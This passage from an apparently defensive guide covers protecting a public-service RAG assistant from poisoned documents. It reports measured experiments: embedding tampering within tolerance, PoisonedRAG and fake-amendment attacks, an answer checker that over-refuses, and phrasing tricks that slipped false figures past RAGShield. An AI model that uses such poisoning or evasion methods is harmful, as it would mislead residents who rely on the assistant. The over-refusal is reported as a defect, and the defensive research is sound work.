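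The rule assumes that the attacker moves only the rival chunk. An attacker who can also turn the correct chunk away from the question has twice the permitted angle to work with. At 0.9999 that is 1.62 degrees, just more than the 1.5-degree margin, so an office worried about an insider with access to the whole index should use the doubled figure.

Margins are often small. On a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the median margin was 5.2 degrees with the embedding model BGE-M3 and 7.4 degrees with the smaller MiniLM. The table covers the questions where the right passage originally ranked first and gives the share for which an attacker could put a rival first.

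| Tolerance | Permitted turn | BGE-M3 | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999 | 0.26° | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% |

The last tolerance is so wide because the researchers needed it to accept 99.9% of the honest embeddings when they ran MiniLM in faster, less precise arithmetic on the Raspberry Pi. An attacker who knew the target passage but not the exact wording of the question succeeded less often, on 4.5% and 2.3% of questions at 0.999.

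Compressed indexes are harder to check in this way. Databases often store embeddings in shortened form to save memory, so the check's tolerance has to allow for the resulting error. Light compression exposed 2% to 15% of questions, and the heaviest kinds exposed nearly all of them. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also attacked a heavily compressed index of 57,638 documents. All 60 altered embeddings passed the check, and the attacker's document ranked first for a quarter of the 60 target questions.

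The margin rule shows whether *some* rival can win, but that exposure doesn't always mean harm, because a particular harmful text may be much farther away. In a test on the Raspberry Pi, the researchers tried to get the assistant to retrieve a note stating that the information wasn't available. At a tolerance of 0.999, the note reached the model for only 2% of questions, and correct answers barely changed. At 0.904, it reached the model for 94%, and correct answers fell from 75% to 39%. The county may be at greater risk than the first result suggests, because the nearest rival to its income page could well be last year's page, which is almost identical but gives the wrong limit.

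### Removing the tolerance

The simplest fix is for the office to compute its own embeddings from the approved text and discard any that came with it, so the supplied embeddings can't affect what the assistant retrieves. On the Raspberry Pi, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recomputed embeddings for 1,745 chunks with MiniLM in 72.9 seconds. An ordinary laptop's processor handled 57,638 documents in 277 seconds with the same model, and 5,000 in 966 seconds with BGE-M3. At the laptop's rates, the county's 28,000 chunks would take a little over two minutes with MiniLM and about an hour and a half with BGE-M3. After that, the office would need to recompute only the chunks that changed.

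For a compressed index, the researchers propose comparing the compressed codes. The checking program computes its own code from the text and requires the stored code to match, accepting a neighbouring code only where a tiny rounding difference could have produced it. It then replaces the stored codes with its own. The check accepted every honest embedding in their samples, on three kinds of computer, and caught all 60 embeddings altered in the earlier attack. Replacing the codes without comparing them would also repair the index, but it wouldn't reveal that someone had tampered with it.

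Both methods depend on a trustworthy embedding model, and comparing codes also requires trustworthy compression settings, so the signed manifest should name the exact version of the model and contain hashes of the settings. Checking can also slow the assistant on a small device. When the Raspberry Pi checked eight chunks a second, its language model generated text 23% to 31% more slowly, so it's better to run the checks when the assistant is idle.

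Wanger's VectorPin protects embeddings after the office has computed them correctly. It creates a signed record for each embedding, containing hashes of the source text and the embedding, and the name of the model. If one of the county's five engineers later alters an embedding in the database, its hash no longer matches the one in the record. Wanger found no such check built into seven widely used products for storing embeddings, so an office will probably have to add one.

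VectorPin doesn't detect an embedding that somebody falsified before signing, so the office should compute its own embeddings. It also doesn't stop an engineer from restoring last year's chunk with its valid record. To prevent that, the office has to compare each record with the current manifest. It also has to add a document identifier to the signed fields so that nobody can move a record to another document.

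### Provenance that travels with a file

The county's manifest covers only what the county has approved, but many of its sources come from elsewhere. Content credentials keep a signed record of a file's origin and edits with the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard, which people use mostly for images, video and audio. Wanger suggests applying such credentials to documents to reveal changes made before a program computes the embeddings.

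If the state attached credentials to its memorandum on income limits, a county reviewer could confirm who issued it even if a colleague had forwarded the file by email. That would make it harder for a dishonest editor to support a false figure with an altered copy. The county would still need its manifest to check whether the state had since issued a newer memorandum or whether a document was missing from the corpus, because the credentials wouldn't show either.

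Extracting a file's text and cutting it into chunks removes the credentials, so the office should check the credentials when the document arrives and record the result in the manifest with the document's hash. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners note that credentials provide context about where content came from but can't establish on their own that it is true. A memorandum with a misprinted limit, for example, could still have valid credentials.

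## Letting only approved versions into the index and the answers

A signed manifest protects people only if a program uses it to keep unapproved text away from the assistant. The program can keep unapproved pages out of the index, or it can discard unapproved chunks after a search finds them. An office can do both, but blocking pages before indexing matters more, because indexed text can spread to places where a later filter can't recognise it.

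### Blocking before indexing

Admission determines whether a document version may enter the index. When an editor publishes a page, the admission program extracts its text, computes the hashes and looks for them in the manifest. It also checks that the page has taken effect. If both checks pass, the program cuts the page into chunks, computes their embeddings and labels each chunk with the document's identifier and version. It then adds the new chunks and removes the old version's chunks in one operation, so the index never holds both income limits at once.

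If something doesn't match, the program sets the file aside and alerts the page's owner. The previous approved version should stay in the index unless it has expired or somebody has withdrawn it. Otherwise, an attacker could remove the income page by submitting a damaged copy.

Admission works only if every route into the index passes through it. The county's synchronisation program and upload screen should send files to the admission program, and only the admission program's account should have permission to write to the index. An office that adds admission to an existing assistant should also build a new index from the approved documents, because old test files would otherwise remain in the index.

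### Filtering after retrieval

A filter checks each chunk that the search returns for a question against the manifest. It discards any chunk that doesn't belong to a current approved version and passes the highest-ranking of the rest to the model. The manifest needs a hash of each chunk, because a filter that checked only a chunk's label would miss an engineer's edit to its text.

The software also needs to retrieve enough chunks that some remain after filtering. Suppose an attacker has planted five pages about the income limit, and all five outrank the true one. If the software retrieves five chunks and then filters them, none remain, and the resident gets no answer. If it retrieves 50, the filter discards the five planted ones, and the true page is probably among the other 45.

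The main advantage of a filter is speed. Once the office removes a version from the manifest, the filter rejects that version's chunks from the next question onwards, even if rebuilding the index takes hours. The disadvantage is that unapproved text stays in the index, where other programs can summarise or copy it.

Giving approved material a higher rank, as Microsoft's Copilot does with authoritative sites, is weaker than either method. If no authoritative site covered a question, an unapproved page could still reach the model.

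### Drafts, old versions and urgent corrections

Drafts should stay out of the index, and SharePoint's search normally skips them. But according to Microsoft's *Draft items are not crawled in SharePoint*, the search includes drafts if an administrator lets everyone who can read a library's files see its drafts, because the account that collects text for the search can then see them too. An administrator who only wanted colleagues to comment on a draft could therefore make an unreviewed limit of $1,300 searchable.

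ServiceNow's *SharePoint Online Search Connector reference* tells administrators to choose "application" permissions instead of "delegated" ones if they want results to show only published versions. But an editor may be able to publish a page that nobody has approved, so the admission program should check the manifest whatever the connector's settings.

Approval alone doesn't identify the current version. In September, last year's income page and the one that takes effect on October 1 both have valid approvals. The software therefore needs a rule with dates:

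usable version: approved, and start date ≤ date the question concerns < end date

Most questions concern the rules in force today, but a caseworker reviewing an application from last August needs the limit that applied then. The office could keep old versions in a separate archive that the software searches only when somebody selects a past date. The software should enforce this rule rather than leave it to the model, because Ahmed and colleagues found that models made little use of a question's date when they read outdated guidance.

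Urgent corrections should still go through admission, but quickly. If the county updated its index only at midnight, a correction approved at 9 a.m. would wait 15 hours, and the assistant would give about a dozen more wrong answers about the income limit in that time. Updating one page as soon as somebody approves it takes very little computing, since the county's pages average seven chunks. If nobody is available to confirm the right figure, the office can take the false version off the manifest and have the assistant refer those questions to a caseworker.

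### A test on building regulations

The most detailed test of a manifest filter is in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, a master's thesis from November 2026. For the thesis, Yingyan He built an assistant that answers questions from the Approved Documents, the UK government's guidance on meeting building regulations. The documents contain many figures comparable to the county's income limit, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and amendments change some of them.

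The assistant ran on LightRAG, an open-source program that searches chunks in the usual way and also builds a knowledge graph. A language model builds the graph by reading every chunk, picking out entities such as "escape stair," recording how they relate, and writing a short description of each entity and relation. For each question, the answering model receives both chunks and descriptions. The main index contained two long documents, which LightRAG cut into 850 chunks and turned into a graph of 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations.

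The test used 150 questions, of which 93 concerned life safety. Before the first attack, He registered ten hypotheses and the tests that would decide them, so the results could not influence either. An attack counted as successful only if the answer omitted the correct value, contained the attacker's value and was not a refusal. Each question ran three times, and the majority result was used.

All four attacks entered the system as ordinary documents:

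- The text attack used the PoisonedRAG method, with up to five passages per question that repeated the question and stated a false value.
- The graph attack added passages that made false claims about where a rule applied, using an entity that appeared in several parts of the regulations.
- The amendment attack added a fake official notice that changed one value.
- The adaptive attack rewrote the planted passages to get past each defence.

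With no defence, the text attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions and the graph attack on 22. The registered hypothesis was that the graph attack would do better. The text attack's 22% success rate is low compared with most earlier experiments, but it understates the damage, because the correct value was missing from about 60% of the answers to attacked questions. Making a rule stricter worked as often as making it looser, at 18.1% of 127 questions each, so lowering the county's limit may be no harder than raising it.

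The amendment notices misled the assistant more often than the success rate showed. He wrote three of them, one of which changed a stair width from 800 mm to 900 mm, and tested each three times on the main index and three times on a larger one that included genuine amendments. All 18 answers repeated the false value and stated that a 2026 amendment had replaced the original. The scoring program still marked ten of them fully correct because they also mentioned the true value as the old rule. An office that tests its assistant by searching answers for the right number could make the same mistake.

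### Three defences in eight combinations

The first defence, a manifest filter, raised the scores of chunks from approved documents and lowered the scores of all others, so the unapproved chunks fell below the top 20 that the model reads. The second, a graph check, deleted relations that conflicted with a table of 145 approved values. The third, an answer checker, used a small language model to compare each sentence of an answer with its cited source, and withheld the answer if it couldn't confirm a sentence.

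He ran every combination against the graph attack on 72 questions, three times each. The last column counts a refusal as a wrong answer.

| Defences | Attack success | Refused | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% |
| Manifest filter | 2% | 0% | 86% |
| Graph check | 17% | 0% | 45% |
| Answer checker | 5% | 72% | 5% |
| Manifest filter and graph check | 2% | 1% | 84% |
| Manifest filter and answer checker | 0% | 77% | 19% |
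| Graph check and answer checker | 5% | 69% | 7% |
| All three | 0% | 80% | 17% |

The three defences together stopped every attack, but the assistant answered fewer questions correctly than it did with no defences, because it refused 80% of them. The manifest filter alone doubled the number of correct answers without causing any refusals.

The answer checker also withheld answers to questions that nobody had attacked, and every combination that included it lost 58 to 74 points of accuracy on those questions. It never found a contradiction, and withheld answers only because it could not confirm them. LightRAG cites whole files, so the checker compared each sentence with many unrelated passages. A checker given the exact passage behind each sentence might do much better.

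The graph check had no measurable effect. Its table covered only about half of the questions, and the attack mostly misstated where a rule applied, which a table of numbers can't show.

In its main configuration, the manifest filter did not measurably reduce accuracy on an index with no planted text. The estimated change was zero, with a statistical margin that allowed for a loss of up to 4.64 points, just inside the limit of 5 that He had registered. When every document is on the manifest, every chunk gets the same bonus, so the bonus can't change the ranking. But the filter also penalised chunks that looked unusual, for example because only one search method had found them. A variant that compared those methods differently lost 32 points. An office would be safer just checking whether each chunk is on the manifest, without scoring how suspicious it looks.

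The adaptive attacks gained nothing against the full defence, since rewriting a passage doesn't put it on the manifest. But the attacker made only one attempt at each passage and never used the answer checker's verdicts to improve it.

### Unapproved text in the graph

With only the manifest filter running, 5 of the 216 answers still gave the attacker's value, although none cited a planted chunk. He later captured everything the model received for two questions where this had happened. In all six captures, the planted claim was in the graph's descriptions and not in the chunks.

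LightRAG writes those descriptions during indexing and can merge material from several documents into one description. The description has no record of which documents it came from, so a filter can't check it against the manifest.

A genuine 2026 amendment got through in the same way. He wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The assistant answered 3 correctly when the amendment wasn't in the index and 16 when it was both indexed and on the manifest. When it was indexed but missing from the manifest, the filter should have brought the score back down to about 3, but the assistant answered 17 correctly. The filter appeared not to reduce accuracy because it wasn't keeping the amendment out. The graph's descriptions contained the amendment's wording for 14 of the 16 questions where this could be checked.

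Blocking unapproved documents before indexing closes this route, because the program that builds the graph never reads them and so can't repeat them in its descriptions. The same reasoning applies to any derived copy that mixes documents, such as a summary of a whole folder. He recommends blocking before indexing but did not test it, though this reasoning makes a strong case for it. Blocking doesn't help when the office approves a page and later withdraws it, because the graph will already contain the page's text. The office then has to rebuild the affected descriptions.

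Not using a graph would also remove this route, but it wouldn't stop poisoning. In a single run with ordinary chunk search, the text attack cut accuracy on the targeted questions from 92% to 71%.

The thesis tested one version of one program, with one answering model and a main index of two documents. Its author also wrote the questions and analysed the results. The percentages could be quite different elsewhere. The finding about the graph is more likely to apply to other software, because it depends on merging text without recording its source, and an office can check whether its own software does that.

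### A check for suspicious wording

Some admission checks scan for dangerous text without verifying that anyone approved it. One such check, in the runbook assistant built by Patel and colleagues, searched each runbook for phrases typical of hidden instructions. It rejected the planted runbook in all 80 analyses run with the check on, but the model never followed that runbook even with the check off. The assistant identified the cause of the failure in 90% of comparable analyses with the check and 85% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

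The check therefore worked as designed but prevented no harm in this test. The planted runbook was also easy to catch because it contained an open command to ignore previous instructions. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that a subtler version that presented the destructive step as standard practice would have passed. Such a check takes little effort and is worth having against hidden instructions, but it can't replace the manifest, because someone can insert a false income limit without using any suspicious phrases.

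### Comparing the retrieved passages

Few researchers have worked on protecting the corpus itself. Of the 64 papers on attacks in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 describe attacks that begin by changing the stored documents. Only 4 of the 56 papers on defences are mainly about protecting those documents or tracing failures back to them. Many of the others describe methods for outvoting false text or filtering it out after retrieval, on the assumption that some will get into the corpus.

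RobustRAG, an influential early example from 2024, has the model answer from separate passages or small groups of passages and then combines the answers, so a few false passages can't dominate the result. This allows a proof of minimum accuracy, the share of questions the system will answer correctly whatever an attacker writes in a limited number of passages. The proof requires the true evidence to outweigh the false. Xu and colleagues report a minimum of 69% to 71% on a multiple-choice test and 31% to 38% on a related test without answer choices.

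*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares passages before the model answers. A separate model reads the question alone and then with each passage, and the change in its internal numbers represents what that passage adds. The software subtracts the part of the change that all the passages share. It then finds a central point that a minority of passages can't move far, discards the passages farthest from that point and keeps at most half of the original set.

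Each test included one false passage among ten retrieved ones. Across three small models, three question sets and three attacks, the attacks succeeded 24% to 65% of the time with no defence, 3% to 11% with RAGSentinel and 3% to 40% with RobustRAG. RAGSentinel lowered accuracy by up to 15 points when there was no attack. It also requires fewer than half of the retrieved passages to be false. When Quan and colleagues planted four or five among the ten, the attacker's answer became more common than the right one.

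*TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three filters. The first groups the passages by meaning and keeps the largest group. The second discards passages that open by repeating the question, as PoisonedRAG texts do. The third uses a language model to check whether each passage contradicts the model's existing knowledge. With 50 passages retrieved and five planted per question, the first two filters cut attack success on three question sets from 67% to 3%, from 87% to 14%, and from 64% to 4%.

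Most of that improvement came from spotting the repeated question, which alone cut the rate on the first set from 67% to 4%. An attacker can avoid the filter by rewording the question. When Munir and colleagues did this, the attack succeeded on 32% of questions, or 15% with the language-model check added. That check took another 16 to 19 seconds per question. The defence also failed when the software retrieved only five passages, too few to group reliably, and attacks then succeeded 85% to 93% of the time.

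### When one page covers the matter

All of these methods need other evidence to compare with the false passage. Suppose the county's assistant retrieves five passages, but only the altered income page gives the limit. A system like RobustRAG would get one answer of $1,300 and four responses that don't answer the question. If it ignored those four, it would return $1,300. If it required several matching answers, it would refuse to answer whether or not the page was correct.

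RAGSentinel would have no group of passages about the limit, so it could not find a centre. It might keep the false page or discard a true one for being unlike the rest. The language-model check in TRIS depends on what the model learned in training. When Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about events after the model's training, the check abstained on all ten, and it would probably do the same for a local income limit. None of these teams tested an edit to the only relevant page, so these predictions are based on how the methods work.

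Voting can also favour outdated figures. In October, three old leaflets with last year's limit might outnumber the new income page, and the majority vote would choose the wrong figure. Keeping the leaflets out of the index prevents this.

Comparing pages is more useful once only approved ones remain. If the income page gives $1,300 and the approved application form gives $1,500, at least one of them is wrong. The assistant should refer the resident to a caseworker and alert the owners of both pages, since comparing the two figures can't show which is right.

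### What the answer should show

An answer that depends on a rule should identify the exact version behind it. For the county's income limit, the details might look like this:

| Detail | Example | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Income limits | Leads the resident to the page |
| Version | 12 | Lets a caseworker find the exact text |
| Effective date | October 1, 2026 | Makes an outdated limit easier to notice |
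| Approval status | Approved by the eligibility unit, August 28, 2026 | Shows who accepted the figure, and when |

Software should copy these details from the manifest, because language models don't reliably supply them. He asked the building-regulation assistant two questions about which official document governed a value, and it named the wrong one or none in all three indexes tested. Five questions, including those two, tested whether it would present a future rule as current. It did so once on each of the two larger indexes, 18 days before the rule took effect. In one of those cases, it cited the amendment but left out the starting date. These numbers are very small, but the results with the fake amendment notices support the same conclusion. A model that describes a document's status in its own words may repeat a planted page's description of itself.

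A confidence score would be a poor substitute. In a separate run by He, the assistant rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. With no planted text, 91% of the answers rated 5 were correct. After the text attack, 62% of the answers rated 5 were correct overall, and 12% were correct for the questions under attack.

The status line should be specific, because "approved" alone could mean that somebody checked the figure against the memorandum or only that a web editor accepted the layout. If the assistant finds no approved page that answers the question, it should tell the resident so and give the office's phone number.

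A page can have all these details and still state the wrong limit, even though an approver signed it. The details make such an error easier to trace, provided the office also records the version number with each answer. If a caseworker later finds that version 12 was wrong, the office can look up which answers relied on it.

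## Detecting changes after publication

The earlier controls can fail without anyone noticing. A former contractor may still have a key to the index, or an approver may sign a page with the wrong limit. The office then needs a way to find the false figure before residents act on it. Four methods can help, and they differ in what they can detect:

| Method | Unapproved edit to a page or chunk | False figure on an approved page |
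|---|---|---|
| Comparing hashes | Detects it | Misses it |
| Reading edit logs | Detects it if the log covers the route used | Detects it only if the edit looks unusual |
| Comparing facts | Detects it if the program can read the figure | Detects it if another source has the right figure |
| Asking test questions | Detects it if a tested answer changes | Detects it if the expected answer came from another source |

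### Comparing hashes

A monitoring program computes the hash of each source page and of each chunk's text in the index, then compares them with the signed manifest. The combination of results shows where somebody made a change:

| Source page | Chunks in the index | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | Match | Nobody has changed the text since approval |
| Differs | Match | Somebody edited the page, but the edit hasn't reached the assistant |
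| Matches | Differ | Somebody edited the index, or an update failed |
| Differs | Differ | An unapproved edit got past the admission check |

The program has to compute each hash from the text itself, because an engineer could also change a hash stored in the index. It has to check for added and missing chunks too.

The program can check embeddings against the signed hashes that the office recorded when it first computed the embeddings. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance, recommends regular integrity audits of an assistant's documents, but Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that OWASP doesn't specify how to tie embeddings to their text.

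Hashing the county's 28,000 chunks should take an ordinary computer a few seconds, so the program could run every ten minutes. Residents ask about the income limit roughly once every 72 minutes, so the program would usually find an altered chunk before the assistant used it. False alarms should be rare once the office has standardized the exact form of its files, so staff can investigate every mismatch.

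Some text, such as a summary that a language model wrote from several pages, has no approved original to compare with. For saved answers, the program can at least check that the document version behind each answer is still current. A more serious gap is that hash checks can't detect errors that were already in a page when it was approved. If an approved page wrongly gives the limit as $1,300, all its hashes will still match.

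### Reading the edit logs

A log can show who made a change and by which route. The NSA, CISA, the FBI and their partners recommend keeping a signed, append-only record of data changes, partly to help trace malicious edits to their source.

The county needs logs for every route into the index, including the vector database, and may have to turn some of them on. In Wanger's survey of database products, Pinecone and Weaviate logged access by default, Qdrant and Milvus could log it but didn't by default, and Chroma had no access log. None of the seven products surveyed kept a tamper-evident record of later changes to stored embeddings.

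The most useful rule is that every change to the index must match an approval. If an engineer's account rewrites a chunk without an approval for that change, the office should investigate, even if the engineer often works on the index.

Unusual editing patterns are weaker evidence. The income page normally changes once a year, shortly before October, so an edit in March is worth checking. So is an edit by someone who has only worked on parking pages. A change that somebody reverses a few hours later is also suspicious, because a daily check could miss it.

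However, a dishonest approver can sign a false limit in September, when limits are usually updated, from her own computer and during working hours. The log will then look the same as it would for an honest update, so someone has to check the figure itself to find the error.

### Why embeddings miss a changed figure

A program can check a page's content by comparing the embeddings of the old and new versions and raising an alarm if their similarity falls by more than a set amount. This method works badly for numbers, though it may seem convenient because the software already computes embeddings.

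*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) changed numbers in 12 passages written in the style of government documents, producing 174 pairs of original and altered text. The mean similarity within a pair was 0.9989 with the embedding model MiniLM and 0.9979 with BGE. An alarm set to go off when similarity fell below 0.95 detected none of the changes with either model. When the threshold was 0.98, it detected one with MiniLM and three with BGE.

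The size of the change had little effect on similarity. Raising a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left the similarity at 0.9998. With MiniLM, changes of less than 1% and changes of more than 100% both reduced similarity by an average of 0.0011. In 100 further pairs made from real tax documents, the lowest similarity was 0.9974.

An office could make the alarm sensitive enough to catch smaller edits, since almost any edit moves the embedding a little, but it would also go off for many harmless changes in wording. The similarity score wouldn't show which changes mattered. A hash is a more reliable way to detect that a document has changed.

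Patil also offers a mathematical proof that this weakness affects every such defence. The proof assumes that a model represents a passage by averaging the lists of numbers for its *n* tokens, the words and pieces of words it reads. If an edit changes *t* of those tokens, the average moves by no more than:

(t / n) × B

B is the largest change in any one token's list. If the figure takes up two of a passage's 200 tokens, the embedding can move by at most 1% of B, whether the limit falls by $200 or by $1,000.

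The proof simplifies how embedding models work. It counts only the altered tokens, but in modern models each token's numbers depend on the words around it, so changing a figure can also change the numbers for the rest of the passage. Some models also don't average the tokens' numbers. The proof is therefore a reasonable explanation of the weakness, but it doesn't establish that every model must have it. The measurements don't depend on the proof.

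In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For four-digit whole numbers, such as the county's income limit, the average was exactly 50%.

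Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 models on physical measurements. On average, the models ranked pairs of measurements correctly by closeness 68% of the time, and the best model reached 75%. The two models examined most closely both rated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, probably because 2.5 and 7.5 look more alike on the page. The same is true of prices such as $1,300 and $1,500, which also look very similar.

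### How RAGShield compares facts

Patil's program, RAGShield, compares the numbers directly instead of using embeddings. In Patil's example, an insider changes the standard deduction for single taxpayers (the amount they can subtract from taxable income) from $15,000 to $15,500.

The program first finds the number and works out what it refers to. It uses fixed patterns to recognise dollar amounts and percentages, 120 more to recognise subjects such as "standard deduction," and 16 to recognise qualifiers such as "single filer." If a sentence contains a number but no subject, the program takes the subject from a nearby sentence. It then stores the fact in four parts:

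standard deduction | single filer | 15,500 | dollars

Next, it looks up the same subject, qualifier and unit in a register of facts from other documents. In the example, three sources give $15,000. The program calculates the share that agree with the new figure:

agreement = sources with the same figure / all other sources = 0 / 3 = 0

With two or more other sources, the program marks a figure as verified if more than 80% agree, suspicious if none do, and disputed otherwise. If there is only one other source and it disagrees, the program marks the figure as suspicious.

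Finally, the program checks whether a change was due. New US tax figures, for example, usually come out once a year, in October or November, and take effect on January 1. The program flags a change at any other time. For the county, this rule would flag a new income limit in March but not in September. The county could also set an alarm to go off if the figure *hasn't* changed by October 1, which would catch an outdated page.

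The calendar is a useful addition but isn't enough on its own. On a smaller set of 100 attacks, it caught 22, mostly ones that used an earlier year's figures. The comparison with other sources caught all 100 without the calendar.

RAGShield then replaces a suspicious passage with one that contains the majority figure. In October, old copies may outnumber the updated income page, so the replacement could bring back last year's limit. The county should send the alarm to a person who can consult the memorandum that set the limit.

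### What the 430 attacks left out

For the main test, Patil took 2,742 passages from five publications of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, and altered figures in them to create 430 attacks. Most of the attacks added $100, $500 or $1,000. Others added $1, or reduced the figure by about 3% to imitate an earlier year's value. RAGShield caught all 430, while a check based on embeddings missed 351 of them.

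This is strong evidence that direct comparison works when another copy of the right figure is available, but the test covered only such cases. The register contained 199 types of claim, such as a particular deduction for a particular kind of taxpayer. Patil attacked only the 86 that appeared in at least two passages, making five changes to each. The other 113 each appeared in only one passage, like the county's income limit. If RAGShield caught every change to the 86 and none to the 113, it would protect 43% of the claim types.

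The program also built its register from the same documents it was protecting. Two sections of one publication could count as two sources, even though one editor might be able to change both. In a separate test with a three-source register, the program detected 83.3% of false figures when all three sources were correct, and 45.8% when somebody had already falsified all three. The published results don't explain why the 83.3% rate was below the perfect score in the main test.

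RAGShield linked 99.8% of the 2,205 numbers in the tax documents to a subject, but this figure doesn't show how many were linked to the right one. On 12 passages with 25 known claims, it found all 25 and five extra ones.

Patil also tried to get around the program using seven strategies that an informed attacker might choose. Overall detection fell to 69.1%, with 43 of 139 attempts succeeding. But that average depends on how often Patil tried each strategy, because each one either always worked or never did:

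| How the attacker writes the figure | Attempts | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike characters for digits | 24 | All |
| As an increase on another figure | 24 | All |
| Split across sentences | 24 | All |
| In a footnote that overrides the text | 24 | All |
| In words | 3 | None |
| As "103.3%" of last year's figure | 16 | None |
| In shortened form, such as "$15.5K" | 24 | None |

An attacker who knows these results would choose one of the last three and expect to succeed every time. Patil argues that such wording also makes the false figure harder for the assistant to use. That may be true of "103.3% of the prior year amount," but a current model should have no trouble with "thirteen hundred dollars." *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) also switches between digits and words, and uses ranges and approximations, to test automated fact-checking.

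The county can close much of this gap by comparing the new page with the old one. If the old page gave the income limit as $1,500 and the program can't find a limit on the new page, it should raise an alarm. The office could also require editors to write all eligibility figures in digits. Neither rule needs a second document that gives the limit.

### Using sources outside the corpus

To check an approved figure, the county needs a register compiled separately from its own pages. Staff could enter each important figure from the original memorandum, with its effective date and a link to the exact passage. Patil suggests filling a register from official agency publications in this way, but didn't test one on the tax documents. The people who edit the pages shouldn't be able to edit the register, because they could then change the figure to $1,300 in both places. Checking against the register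 wouldn't reveal a misprint in the original memorandum.

A language model could extract facts that fixed patterns can't match. In *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, González and Díaz (2026) used one to list the facts in each document, each as a subject, an attribute and a value, and then compared the values across documents. The model found 34 of 40 selected facts, missing four of the nine about history. In a separate comparison of original and altered documents, 24 of 27 facts had a recognisable counterpart in the other version.

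The second result probably overstates how well the comparison would work automatically. The researchers accepted "exact value" and "precise value" as the same attribute, but their program requires the words to match apart from capital letters and accents, so it could treat two conflicting figures as separate facts and fail to flag the conflict. For its most important figures, the county should give each fact a fixed name, such as "income limit, household of one," and check that the program finds it.

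Honest documents also contradict one another. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025), a program that searches for contradictory evidence flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts. People confirmed 23 of those contradictions, or 3.3% of the 700. The program may have missed others, so 3.3% is a minimum. In the study's larger collection of contradictions, 54.7% involved numbers.

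The county should therefore expect a backlog of genuine contradictions when it first runs such a program. Semnani and colleagues also found that eight experienced Wikipedia editors identified 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with the program than with their usual tools.

### Asking test questions on a schedule

These methods all inspect documents, but the office also needs to know what answers residents get. A program can send the assistant the same questions every day and compare its answers with figures from the outside register. This tests the whole system, including saved answers and summaries that hashes can't check.

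Because a changed limit affects only people with incomes near it, the office should ask about incomes just below and just above the true limit:

| Test question | Right answer | What a wrong answer may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "I make $1,499 a month. Do I qualify?" | Yes | A limit that is too low |
| "I make $1,501 a month. Do I qualify?" | No | A limit that is too high |

If the county asked two questions a day about each of 100 important figures, it would add 200 questions to the 2,000 that residents ask daily. A daily test would find a false income limit after half a day on average, and about ten residents would have asked about it by then. The program could shorten the delay by also asking the relevant questions as soon as a page changes.

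A program that checks a model's answers for changes should compare the figure or the yes-or-no decision in each answer, because the wording can vary even when nothing is wrong. Fasolino gave a model the same text twice in 147 tests, and the two answers matched word for word only 88.4% of the time, though the number of correct answers barely changed, from 115 to 114. Of the answers that repeated a planted falsehood, 57.6% also declined to commit to an answer, so a program that treated every refusal as safe would miss them.

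The expected answers have to change when the rules do. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, point out that fixed pairs of questions and answers go out of date as documents change. If the expected answers come from the outside register, one approved entry can update them on the day a new limit takes effect. If they came from the published page, a false edit to that page would change both the expected answer and the assistant's answer, so the test would not detect it.

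Ordinary maintenance can also cause alarms. These may reveal errors worth finding, but they aren't evidence of tampering. Kim and colleagues ran 28,500 tests in which they altered the documents, the retrieved text or the search settings, then checked whether the answer changed when it should. Moving the boundaries between chunks before indexing led to unexpected results in 7.3% to 11.0% of tests, depending on the set of questions. In one case, the assistant had correctly answered that a runner's main obstacle was a sprained ankle. After the boundaries moved, it retrieved a different part of the text and answered that the obstacle was her full-time job.

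A correct answer doesn't prove that the documents haven't been tampered with. When Kim and colleagues planted contradictions, the assistant failed to respond as expected in 11.5% to 27.6% of tests, sometimes repeating its old answer. González and Díaz describe four cases in which the assistant answered correctly even though the retrieved text included a contradictory statement. In one, it gave the right speed of light although one retrieved passage put it at about 250,000 kilometres per second, nearly 50,000 too low.

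A false leaflet in the county's corpus might therefore mislead some residents even though the test question got the right answer. If the leaflet caused a wrong answer one time in five, a single daily question would miss it on 80% of days, and the chance of missing it for a whole week would be 0.8⁷, or about 21%. The test program should check the retrieved passages as well as the answer, and raise an alarm if any of them gives a different limit.

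Standard quality scores for AI assistants are a poor way to detect changed documents. One common score measures only whether the retrieved text supports the answer. After making their alterations, Kim and colleagues compared four such scores with the correct answers on four sets of financial questions. At most 12% of the answers that any score flagged were faulty.

### How many alarms are real

A detector that is right most of the time can still produce mostly false alarms, because false edits are rare. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a false figure, as in the earlier example, and review stops three-quarters of these, so one edit in 4,000 reaches the assistant with a false figure. Suppose also that the detector catches 95% of false edits and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. It would then raise about 84 false alarms for every false edit it catches.

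Out of 4,000 edits, the detector would on average catch 0.95 false ones and wrongly flag about 80 good ones:

share of alarms that are real = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.02 × 3,999) ≈ 0.012

Only about one alarm in 85 would be real, but checking them all is still worthwhile. The county makes only 200 edits a week, so staff would see about four false alarms a week. If each takes 15 minutes to check against the source, the work would take an hour a week, and the office would find a false figure about once every 21 weeks.

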